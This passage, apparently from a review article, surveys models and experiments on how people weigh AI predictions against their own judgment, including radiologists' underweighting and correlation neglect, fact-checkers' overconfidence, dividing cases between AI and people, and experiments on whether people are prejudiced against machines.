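The result compares the AI with a physician who counts evidence twice. Even where the AI does better, the physician's cues could still improve the answer, so the result is limited evidence about the value of human information. In the bottom row of the table, ideal use of both gives an error of 0.423, against 0.429 for the AI alone. That gain is small, but it would be larger if the physician had more cues that the AI lacked.

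Based on this model, the paper also proposes a remedy, which is to train AI systems to predict what people miss rather than what they already know. In the original pneumonia case, a system that reported only what the physician had overlooked would have reported 0, so the physician would not have counted any information twice.

### What if nobody knows how the two are related?

The ideal reasoner may be an unfair standard, because a person could reason flawlessly and still fall short of it for lack of data. To meet it, a physician would have to know how often the AI is right in each kind of disagreement and how its mistakes relate to their own. In statistical terms, they would need to know the joint distribution of the truth, the human's information and the AI's output. Few people have the records to estimate this distribution, and existing records can become outdated whenever a developer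 releases a new model.

Byun and Wilder study a decision-maker who knows everything except how closely the AI's output tracks the truth. For example, a scientist could easily ask an AI to forecast the results of a hundred possible experiments and compare its forecasts with their own, but would have to run the experiments to find out which forecasts were right. The scientist wants a way of using the AI that does at least as well as ignoring it in every situation they consider possible, and better in at least one.

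If the scientist knew the joint distribution, any non-redundant information would help. Without knowing it, the scientist can still guarantee an improvement if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the scientist's. The scientist works out what the AI would be expected to forecast given their own forecast, then moves their own forecast by a small fraction of the difference between the AI's actual forecast and the expected one. The fraction must be small enough to be safe even if the AI is as uninformative as the scientist thinks it could be.

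A guarantee is still possible if the errors are positively correlated, but their covariance, a measure of how far they move together, must be below a limit. The limit is the AI's minimum covariance with the truth multiplied by the share of variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If the AI's minimum covariance with the truth is 0.4 and half the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, the limit is 0.2. For a better forecaster, with only a tenth noise, it is 0.04. The guarantee is therefore hardest to get for the most expert people when the AI tends to make the same mistakes as they do.

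Errors should also be positively correlated when information overlaps, since a blurred X-ray can mislead everyone who reads it. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The ForecastBench figure probably exaggerates how much people and AI share mistakes. A probability forecast for a yes-or-no event will be too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, which makes all forecasters' errors look alike.

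The researchers also tried prompts designed to make the AI's errors less like people's. Only one, which told the model to reason as a contrarian, produced a negative correlation (−0.34), and only for the survey experiments. Combining those forecasts with the human ones gave a squared error about 6 percent lower than the best use of the human forecasts alone.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that knowing one's own accuracy does not solve the problem either. The parties in its model are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that when one of them gives a probability of 90 percent, the event happens 90 percent of the time. In an example built like the one in the paper's proof, a physician and an AI system estimate the probability of a fracture in 41 patients.

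| Patients | Truth | AI's estimate | Physician's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Fracture | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | No fracture | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | Fracture | 100% | 20% |

The AI and the physician are both calibrated. The AI gives 40 patients a 90 percent chance of a fracture, and 36 of them have one. The physician gives 5 of those 40 a 20 percent chance, and 1 of the 5 has a fracture. If each answers yes above 50 percent, the AI makes 4 mistakes and the physician makes 1. If they follow whoever is more confident, they get all 4 patients without a fracture wrong, because the AI is 90 percent sure those patients have a fracture and the physician is only 80 percent sure they don't.

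If another 41 patients are added with the roles reversed, the physician and the AI each make 5 mistakes alone, but the rule makes 8, and so does averaging the two probabilities. Someone with good records of past cases would make no mistakes, because they would have noticed that there was never a fracture when one party said 90 percent and the other said 20 percent.

Peng and colleagues prove that almost every fixed rule for turning the parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer has this problem. The only rules that never do worse than the *least* accurate party, in any possible situation, essentially always follow the same party. The one useful exception is that they can switch to another party who is completely certain. Being 95 percent sure is not enough, because that figure is an average over all such cases, and the party may be right far less often when the other disagrees. The result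 still allows one party to decide and the other to step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that averaging or following the more confident party usually fails. It also applies only to the number of correct yes-or-no answers. If the goal is accurate probabilities, scored by squared error, averaging always does at least as well as the less accurate party.

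Combining opinions can still work reliably if their errors are independent, which is hard to ensure when people and AI use the same evidence. It can also work if someone has learned from past cases how the two sets of answers relate to the truth. People can also look beyond the two probabilities. Campagner and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting the way someone combines the answers depend on the details of the case. For example, a physician who disagrees with the AI can look at the X-ray again, much as the law students could open the page that their assistant cited.

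These results make underweighting harder to interpret. The cautious rule that Byun and Wilder describe gives the AI less influence than someone who knew the joint distribution would. A person who underweights an unfamiliar AI may be prejudiced against it or sensibly careful about a system whose accuracy they cannot check. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their radiologists updated their beliefs badly or updated them well from a mistaken picture of the AI. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment must give people enough information, or enough practice with feedback, to learn how the AI's errors relate to their own.

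## Experiments on how individuals weigh AI input

Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment that recorded working radiologists' judgments with and without AI, and compared them with the judgments that the best possible use of the same information would produce.

### Radiologists with and without AI

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (which affects the heart or the centre of the chest).

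The researchers showed the radiologists X-rays alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and calculated its probabilities from the image alone, so the history was complementary information that only the radiologists could have.

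Each radiologist worked both with and without AI, because radiologists differ widely in skill and comparing separate groups would have required far more of them. The largest group, of 159, judged a different set of 15 patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would not remember earlier answers. The remaining 35 judged 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

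Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these abnormalities have no definitive test and doctors order the existing tests selectively. The specialists judged every case from the X-ray and the history, and the researchers counted an abnormality as present if the panel's average probability was above 50 percent. A panel can be wrong, especially on borderline cases, but the main results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases on which the panel was clear.

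The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Accuracy here is the chance that a patient with the abnormality gets a higher predicted probability of having it than a patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The AI scored 0.85. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgments scored 0.88, so those judgments added useful information.

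Seeing the clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's verdicts by 4 percent. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to that gap. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent.

The average effect was close to zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. The AI's predictions helped when the predicted probability of an abnormality was below 20 percent. When the probability was mid-range, radiologists who saw it made more wrong decisions than those who did not. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and hurt those who had confidently ruled out an abnormality. An ideal reasoner would not do worse on average with the predictions in any of these groups, so the losses must come from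 how the radiologists used them.

### Estimating underweighting and correlation neglect

To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the cases that a radiologist had judged both with and without AI. Everything in it is in log-odds, the scale on which independent evidence adds up:

judgment with AI = d × own judgment + b × AI's evidence

Here d is the weight on the radiologist's own judgment and b is the weight on the AI's evidence. For an ideal reasoner, both weights are 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knew. Underweighting the AI's evidence lowers b. Under correlation neglect, the radiologist treats the AI's whole prediction as new evidence, including any part that overlaps with what they already knew.

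The radiologist's own judgment is their answer without AI. The researchers calculated the AI's evidence at face value from how often the abnormality is present when the AI makes a given prediction. To find out what the AI added, they trained a model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones together. Suppose a radiologist estimates 30 percent, the AI predicts 60 percent, and the panel found the abnormality in 35 percent of such cases. The AI's prediction then justifies raising the radiologist's estimate only from 30 to 35 percent.

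A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may also give slightly different answers. The researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same case to keep this random variation from distorting the weights.

They then compared versions of the equation. The version in which radiologists took the AI's predictions at face value fitted far better than the versions in which they allowed for overlap, scoring 3.3 against 29 and 32 on a statistic where lower means a better fit. In this version, the weight was 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own judgment. The radiologists therefore made both mistakes, treating the predictions as independent evidence and giving that evidence too little weight.

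In the pneumonia example from the previous section, the physician starts at −0.5 and the AI's report of +1.0 contains nothing new. With the radiologists' weights, the physician would end at 0.88 × (−0.5) + 0.26 × 1.0 = −0.18. That is a 46 percent chance of pneumonia, but the correct answer is 38 percent.

The estimated weight depends on what the researcher assumes about overlap. Under the assumption that radiologists allowed for it fully, considering all of a patient's possible abnormalities, the weight on the AI was 0.53. A researcher who relied on that assumption would have concluded that radiologists gave the AI about half the weight it deserved, rather than about a quarter.

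As a further test, the researchers sorted judgments by whether the AI's prediction, taken at face value, pointed in the same direction as the information it added. The table compares how seeing the prediction changed the radiologists' average error with the changes implied by two versions of the equation. Error is the gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, and it averaged about 0.22 across the experiment.

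| AI's prediction at face value | Share of judgments | Observed change in error | Underweighting only | Underweighting and correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25% | −0.095 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52% | +0.032 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

With underweighting alone, AI should have reduced errors in all three groups. Only the version with both mistakes correctly predicts whether errors rose or fell in each group, which is good evidence that correlation neglect was part of the problem. It was probably not the whole problem, because errors clearly rose in the second group, which contains more than half of the judgments, and this version predicts almost no harm there.

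Forty-eight percent of the radiologists improved with AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which people who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more.

Few of the radiologists expressed distrust of the AI, so distrust probably doesn't explain the low weight they gave it. Before they started, they saw 50 example cases with the AI's predictions, along with figures comparing its accuracy with that of other radiologists. In a survey at the end, 16 percent thought the AI was inaccurate and 13 percent thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

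### Distrust or overconfidence

People can give AI too little influence because they underestimate its reliability or overestimate their own. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) separated these explanations in a fact-checking experiment.

In the experiment's first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65 percent of which were true. For each statement, they saw a probability that it was true, produced by GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when the experiment ran in 2024. Participants could search the web, but GPT-4o had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, could win a further prize for accurate probabilities, and learned after each judgment whether the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated the AI's probabilities, explained to participants what this meant, and checked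 that they understood.

Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time, but the results differed greatly between cases. When the AI's probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, participants did worse than if they had followed it. When the AI gave even odds, participants were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had followed it.

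People therefore gave the AI too little influence when it was confident, and they were also too sure of their own conclusions. Of the statements they rated certainly false, 29 percent were true, and of those they rated certainly true, 16 percent were false. But these figures describe people's final answers, which already combine their own evidence with the AI's.

To separate the two, the researchers ran a second stage with new participants. In one condition, people saw the AI's probability for each statement. In another, they knew only the overall share of true statements, so any difference between their answers had to come from what they knew or looked up. The researchers then adjusted each of these answers to match how often statements with that rating were true. For instance, if statements that people rated at 90 percent were true 75 percent of the time, they recorded the person's own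 evidence as 75 percent.

The researchers then worked out how people combined this evidence with the AI's probability. They assumed that stronger personal evidence for a statement always leads to a higher answer. Among statements with the same AI probability, a person whose evidence is stronger than that of 80 percent of people should therefore give a higher answer than 80 percent of people. The researchers matched ranks in this way to infer which answer people gave for each combination of personal evidence and AI probability, without asking anyone to judge a statement twice. They also adjusted for differences in effort between the two conditions.

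People's answers changed far too sharply with their own evidence, but by nearly the right amount with the AI's probability. The researchers calculated that correcting people's response to the AI would raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while correcting their overconfidence would raise it by 1.7 points, out of a possible gain of 2.2.

The researchers also fitted roughly the same equation they had used for the radiologists. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. Both groups gave the AI too little influence compared with themselves, but the fact-checkers did so mainly by overweighting their own evidence and the radiologists by underweighting the AI's.

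Suppose a person's evidence about a claim adds 0.5 to its log-odds and the AI's independent evidence subtracts 0.7. Starting from even odds, the correct total is −0.2, so the claim is probably false.

| | Weight on own evidence | Weight on AI | Answer | If own weight were 1 | If AI weight were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | +0.24 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Radiologists | 0.88 | 0.26 | +0.26 | +0.32 | −0.26 |

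With either set of weights, the person wrongly concludes that the claim is probably true, and with almost the same confidence. Persuading the fact-checker to take the AI fully seriously would not correct the answer, but making them less sure of themselves would. For the radiologist it is the other way round. (This holds only because the evidence in the example does not overlap.)

So low influence alone is not evidence of distrust. The fact-checkers showed little sign of distrust, and increasing their trust in the AI would have addressed very little of their loss. The radiologists' weights are consistent with distrust, but also with a general tendency to underreact to new information, which experiments on human judgment often find. Neither experiment can detect prejudice against AI, because neither presented the same advice as coming from a person.

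The two sets of weights are not perfectly comparable. For the radiologists, the equation uses their unaided answers, as given, for "own judgment". A radiologist who was equally overconfident with and without AI could therefore have a weight close to 1. Agarwal and colleagues found similar results after adjusting the unaided answers for this kind of error, so overconfidence is a less likely explanation.

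Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Two experiments cannot establish this because they differed in much more than the participants' expertise. For example, the fact-checkers' evidence overlapped little with the AI's. Among true statements, and also among false ones, the correlation between the probabilities people gave without AI help and the AI's own was 0.2 or less.

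### Reduced effort

AI can also reduce how much evidence people gather. When the fact-checkers saw the AI's probabilities, their average time per statement fell from about 48 to 45 seconds, and they used outside sources for 63 percent of statements, down from 69 percent. The reduction was concentrated in statements where the AI was confident. In the first stage, people spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave even odds.

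Some of this is sensible, since searching is less useful when the answer is already nearly certain. The resulting loss was also small. It was clearest on statements that the AI rated less than 25 percent likely to be true, where people's own evidence would have led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often than without AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite a larger effect from a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40 percent. But in the radiology experiment, people took about 4 percent longer with AI, so hurried work is unlikely to explain why their performance didn't improve.

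### Dividing the cases instead

If people misuse AI predictions, an organisation could withhold some predictions from them and let the AI decide other cases alone. Both research teams calculated the best way to assign each case using only the AI's prediction.

For airspace opacity, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy depends on how costly a missed diagnosis is compared with a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists made ideal use of the predictions, the best policy would have them handle many more cases with AI assistance. The calculation assumes that radiologists would work the same way if they knew they were being given the hard cases.

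The fact-checking team tested its policies on people. In the second stage of the experiment, each participant judged statements under several arrangements, with these results:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
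| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest after seeing its probability | 74.9% |

When people made every decision, the AI's help made them more accurate, but no more accurate than the AI alone. When they decided only the cases on which the AI was unsure, the combined decisions were significantly more accurate than the AI's alone. People's knowledge was therefore useful, but they lost the benefit in the first setup by overruling the AI when it was confident. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made no detectable difference, presumably because a probability near 50 percent gives little information.

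A formula that used both the AI's probabilities and people's final answers would have been right about 75.3 percent of the time. Dividing the cases achieved nearly all of that gain without requiring people to combine evidence better.

The August 2026 version of the paper adds a calculation for a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers kept the accuracy people showed at each AI probability in the first stage and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with Sol's on a sample of 5,000 statements.

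| AI system | AI alone | People decide after seeing its probability | Best division of cases | Share of cases left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, letting people make every decision is slightly better than using the AI alone. With Sol and web search, it is 3.4 percentage points worse, even though people behave the same way in both calculations. People lose accuracy by relying too much on themselves when the AI is confident, and Sol is confident about many more statements. The same overconfidence therefore lowers accuracy more as the AI improves. People should still make about one in seven of the decisions, but they add only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o.

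Nobody in this calculation worked with Sol. It assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever system produced it, but they might search less if they knew that the system was very accurate. Statements that are still difficult for a model with web access may also be harder for people than the ones that were difficult for GPT-4o, in which case even the 0.4-point gain is too optimistic. The gain may also be overstated because Sol's accuracy is probably higher than 86.4 percent. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

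### Knowing when one's own information matters

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) examines whether people notice when they hold a particular fact the AI lacks, which neither of the previous experiments required. It reports three online experiments on demand forecasting. In the first of the three, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. For some products, they had useful information that the algorithm did not.

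People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using nearly the same weight for every product. This pattern, called *naïve advice weighting*, led them to follow the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not. It raised prediction errors by 20 to 61 percent.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas and 100 mugs. The manager predicts 140 umbrellas, knowing that a school has just ordered 40 extra, an order missing from the algorithm's data. The manager also predicts 140 mugs, but only on a hunch. The shop then sells 140 umbrellas and 100 mugs. A manager who always averages the two predictions would predict 120 for each product and be off by 20 both times.

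No other constant weight would lower the average error. Trusting the algorithm more would reduce the error on mugs and increase the error on umbrellas by the same amount, leaving the average at 20. The manager could avoid both errors by relying on the order and ignoring the hunch. Experiments that report only how far people move towards advice on average have a problem, because that average can look reasonable even when the weight is wrong in every case.

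In the second experiment, the researchers showed people which types of input data the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Prediction errors fell by 25 percent because people could better tell when to depart from the algorithm's prediction. A manager who knows that the algorithm uses past sales and prices, but not new bulk orders, can see that the school's order is worth adding.

The third experiment discouraged averaging and encouraged people to use their private information only to decide how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction. In the example, the manager would start from the algorithm's 100 umbrellas and add the school's 40, without making a separate forecast. The intervention reduced errors by 34 percent.

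These simple changes produced large improvements, but the improvements may depend on people having a distinct fact to add. The radiologists had also been told that their AI used only the X-ray, yet they still treated its predictions as independent evidence. A radiologist who knows the AI's input can tell that it didn't use the patient's history, but not whether its prediction reflects the same shadow the radiologist has already noticed or a different one.

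The house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues lies somewhere in between. People who saw photographs had to judge for themselves what each one implied about the price, and they beat the AI on average.

Simple averaging could also have produced that gain, so it does not show that people knew which photographs mattered. If a house is worth $500,000 and the two estimates are $420,000 and $560,000, their average of $490,000 is closer than either. To test whether people knew, researchers would have to check whether they departed further from the AI's estimate when a photograph showed something important, such as a ruined roof.

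Another approach is to show people the evidence behind an AI's conclusion so that they can judge what it adds. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of AI assistance for people rating whether claims were factually correct. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. Someone who sees the evidence can recognise a source they have already read, or notice that the evidence does not support the verdict. They cannot do either from a probability alone, like the ones shown to the radiologists and fact-checkers.

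## Experiments on whether people are prejudiced against machines

The radiologists and fact-checkers might have discounted the same advice from a colleague just as heavily. To test for prejudice against machines, researchers have to change only the stated source of the advice.

### What the test holds fixed

Suppose physicians move 30 percent of the way towards an AI system's estimates, when moving 50 percent would give the most accurate answers. If they also move 30 percent when they think the same estimates come from a colleague, their caution is not specific to machines. If they move 45 percent for the colleague, the stated source accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points by which they fall short with the AI. A researcher who records only the 30 percent cannot tell these cases apart. Overconfidence, which explained most of the fact-checkers' loss, could also produce that figure.

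Comparing the AI with an actual colleague would not show whether people are prejudiced against machines, because the colleague's estimates would differ in content as well as in origin. Some researchers use both kinds of partner but vary the stated source independently of the true one, so that some people deal with a machine they believe is human and others with a human they believe is a machine.

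People may make less use of a machine for at least four reasons, and researchers need a different comparison to detect each.

| Motive | What the person thinks | What researchers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | The AI is often wrong | Evidence about its accuracy |
| Prejudice | The same input is less welcome from a machine | The stated source, with expected accuracy held fixed |
| Willingness to exploit | Taking advantage of a machine hurts nobody | Who receives the machine's earnings, or whether taking advantage pays |
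| Image concerns | Others will think less of me for relying on AI | Who can see the reliance |

### Cooperation with bots in a repeated game

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had participants play a prisoner's dilemma. They independently varied whether the partner was a human or a machine and which of the two they told participants it was. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

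The 698 participants, recruited through an online labour market, each played at least 50 rounds with one partner. Of the 350 who played with a person, 180 were told that their partner was a bot (a program that plays automatically). Of the 348 who played with a bot, 160 were told that it was a person. Everyone else was told the truth. The bots used the learning algorithm S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

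People cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined during the game while cooperation with bots held steady. But disclosing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bots' advantage. People cooperated more with bots that passed as human than with actual humans, but they cooperated less with disclosed bots until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen to a similar level.

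Labeling a partner as a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in round 1. In rounds 2 and 3, people cooperated significantly less with partners labeled as bots, whatever those partners had done before. The estimates are too imprecise to show that people start without prejudice and then judge a bot's moves more harshly. On the regression's scale, the label's effect was 0.13 in round 1 and 0.47 in round 2, with standard errors of about 0.15, so some penalty may have existed from the start.

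Rounds 2 and 3 give the best evidence that the label itself mattered, because the researchers could compare people whose partners had made the same choices. Over 50 rounds, the bots adapted to their partners. S++ has a target payoff, which falls when its partner defects, and a lower target makes it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. People defected more against disclosed bots, so those bots' targets fell further. The ten-point loss may therefore include the effects of the bots' responses to people as well as people's responses to the label.

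The penalty lasted through all 50 rounds, even as people gained experience. A simple attempt at persuasion did not remove it either. The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that, according to the data, people do better when they treat it like a human. They behaved much like those who were told only that their partner was a bot.

### Prejudice or willingness to exploit

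Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this penalty a prejudice, but people's choices alone do not show whether they expected bots to cooperate less or cared less about treating them well. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by also asking participants to predict their partner's choice. Each participant played a game once, with a human or with an AI agent that cooperated about as often as humans did.

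The clearest result came from the Trust game. The first player can end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or cooperate by letting the second player decide. The second player can give both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 points each and a defector gets 50, so nobody gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates.

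| Game and role | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Second players in the Trust game knew that their partner had already cooperated, so distrust cannot explain why they were less than half as likely to return the favour to an AI as to a human. People also reported feeling guilty about exploiting a human but not an AI. The results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken were similar but weaker, and both were only just statistically significant on a test for a difference in one direction.

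This fits the definition of prejudice, but it need not involve a low opinion of machines. A program has no use for money, so a person may see no reason to give it any. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 never told participants what happened to the machine's earnings.

They then ran an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between a selfish and a more generous division of money. People chose the generous option 29.9 percent of the time when their partner was human and 14.5 percent when it was a machine and they knew nothing about its earnings. When they knew that the machine's earnings would go to a person, the figure was about 24 percent, which closed more than half of the gap between human and machine partners. When they were told that nobody would receive the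 earnings, they chose it only 9.4 percent of the time.

Willingness to exploit machines also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Among second players in the Trust game, 66 percent cooperated with a human and 56 percent with an AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41 percent cooperated with a human and 42 percent with an AI. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. People in Japan may still exploit AI more than humans by an amount the experiment was too small to detect, but the gap between cooperation with humans and with AI was significantly smaller than in the United States.

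People's willingness to cooperate with a machine also depends on how it behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played prisoner's dilemmas with humans or with agents based on large language models. Players exchanged messages before each round and, in the main experiment, knew whether their partner was a machine. The researchers instructed some agents to help their partner, some to pursue only their own interest, and some to balance the two. People cooperated with the balanced agents about as often as with humans. They cooperated less with the selfish agents, which often broke promises, and with the helpful ones, which always kept them.

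The key results stayed the same when the researchers withheld the partner's identity. If the label had made people cooperate less with the helpful agents, withholding it should have removed the difference. People may have guessed that they were dealing with machines, but a simpler explanation is that many took advantage of a partner who always cooperated. Some penalty may remain even for the balanced agents, since people broke promises to them more often than to humans despite rating them as more trustworthy.

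These games provide little evidence about how well people combine information with machines. A physician who rejects an AI system's correct diagnosis gains nothing at the system's expense and makes a worse decision. Of the games in the table, Stag Hunt is closest to this situation because both players do best by working together. Its gap of six percentage points was not statistically significant, but with about 100 people in each group, the true gap could be as large as 16 points. Sharing information also takes effort, and none of these games tested whether people who feel no obligation to a machine put less effort into telling it what they know.

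### The dispute over algorithmic advice

Studies of advice are more relevant, because the person taking the advice usually just wants the right answer. Their results are mixed on whether people dislike machines. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) contrasts two well-known findings. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) reported *algorithm aversion*, in which people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans. Logg and colleagues (2019) reported *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for algorithmic advice, in other settings.

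Both can be true, since people may start out willing to use an algorithm and then give up on it once it errs. This is distrust, and may be an overreaction. It would also be prejudice if people forgave a human adviser for the same mistakes.

Later research has looked for the conditions that produce each response, including the type of task. According to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), people in an experiment by Castelo and colleagues expressed more trust in a human than in an algorithm on 77 percent of tasks. People tend to accept algorithms for objective questions that depend on data and resist them for subjective or moral ones. This pattern could reflect a reasonable belief about what algorithms do well, so it is weak evidence of prejudice.

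People's own experience also affects whether they follow an algorithm. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes a field experiment in which ride-sharing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when it conflicted with their experience. The drivers may have been stubborn, or they may have had information about those places that the algorithm lacked. In another experiment in the overview, managers could hire workers themselves or leave the choice to an algorithm. The share who used the algorithm rose from 34 to 50 percent when managers received feedback on their own hiring performance, which suggests that many had avoided it out of overconfidence.

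The effect of an adviser's track record can also depend on whether the adviser is a person or a machine. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), advisers tried to persuade participants in conversation. A record of helpful advice made language models more persuasive but did not do the same for human advisers. The language models' messages were about four times as long as the humans', so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the source. A cleaner test compares participants who all talked to humans. Just over half of them believed that their adviser was an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they were persuaded (51 and 47 percent). But participants formed these beliefs themselves, so those who suspected an AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

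Two further experiments in the *Management Science* overview found opposite preferences. In one, customers of a financial firm were more willing to take AI-based investment advice when a human adviser was involved, although they did not think this improved the advice. This is better evidence of a preference for humans than most studies of algorithm aversion provide, because expected accuracy cannot explain it. In the other, people faced a risk that their financial adviser would betray them. They rejected advice from human experts, which reduced their earnings by 20 percent, but did not reject advice from algorithms that carried the same monetary risk. People can therefore prefer an algorithm because it lacks human motives.

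### Labels on advice from language models

Before language models became common, field experiments found that customers and workers respond badly when a chatbot discloses that it is a machine. In a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues, a chatbot sold as well as professional salespeople, but purchases fell when it disclosed this. The *Management Science* overview describes a similar experiment with more than 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a voice chatbot. Disclosure reduced their engagement, though less when the chatbot used interjections and filler words.

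Experiments with language models find a penalty in some settings but not in others, and two that used nearly the same method reached different results. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debated it with a chatbot. The chatbot followed the same instructions throughout, but some participants thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 percentage points when the chatbot was labelled as an AI and by about 13 when it was labelled as a person. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to find a machine less threatening and more neutral.

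Participants rated the chatbot as less neutral when they knew it was an AI. In a statistical analysis, this difference in perceived neutrality accounted for about two-thirds of the label's effect, which suggests that the label alone made people distrust the chatbot. But participants gave these ratings after the debate, so people whose minds had not changed may have rated their opponent as biased for that reason. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Those people resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but excluding them still left a human-label group unusually ready to believe what it was told.

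In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that human and AI labels made no meaningful difference in debates about conspiracy theories in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the topic is their health, or that attitudes towards chatbots worsened between the two experiments. Neither experiment varied the topic or the date, so both explanations are guesses.

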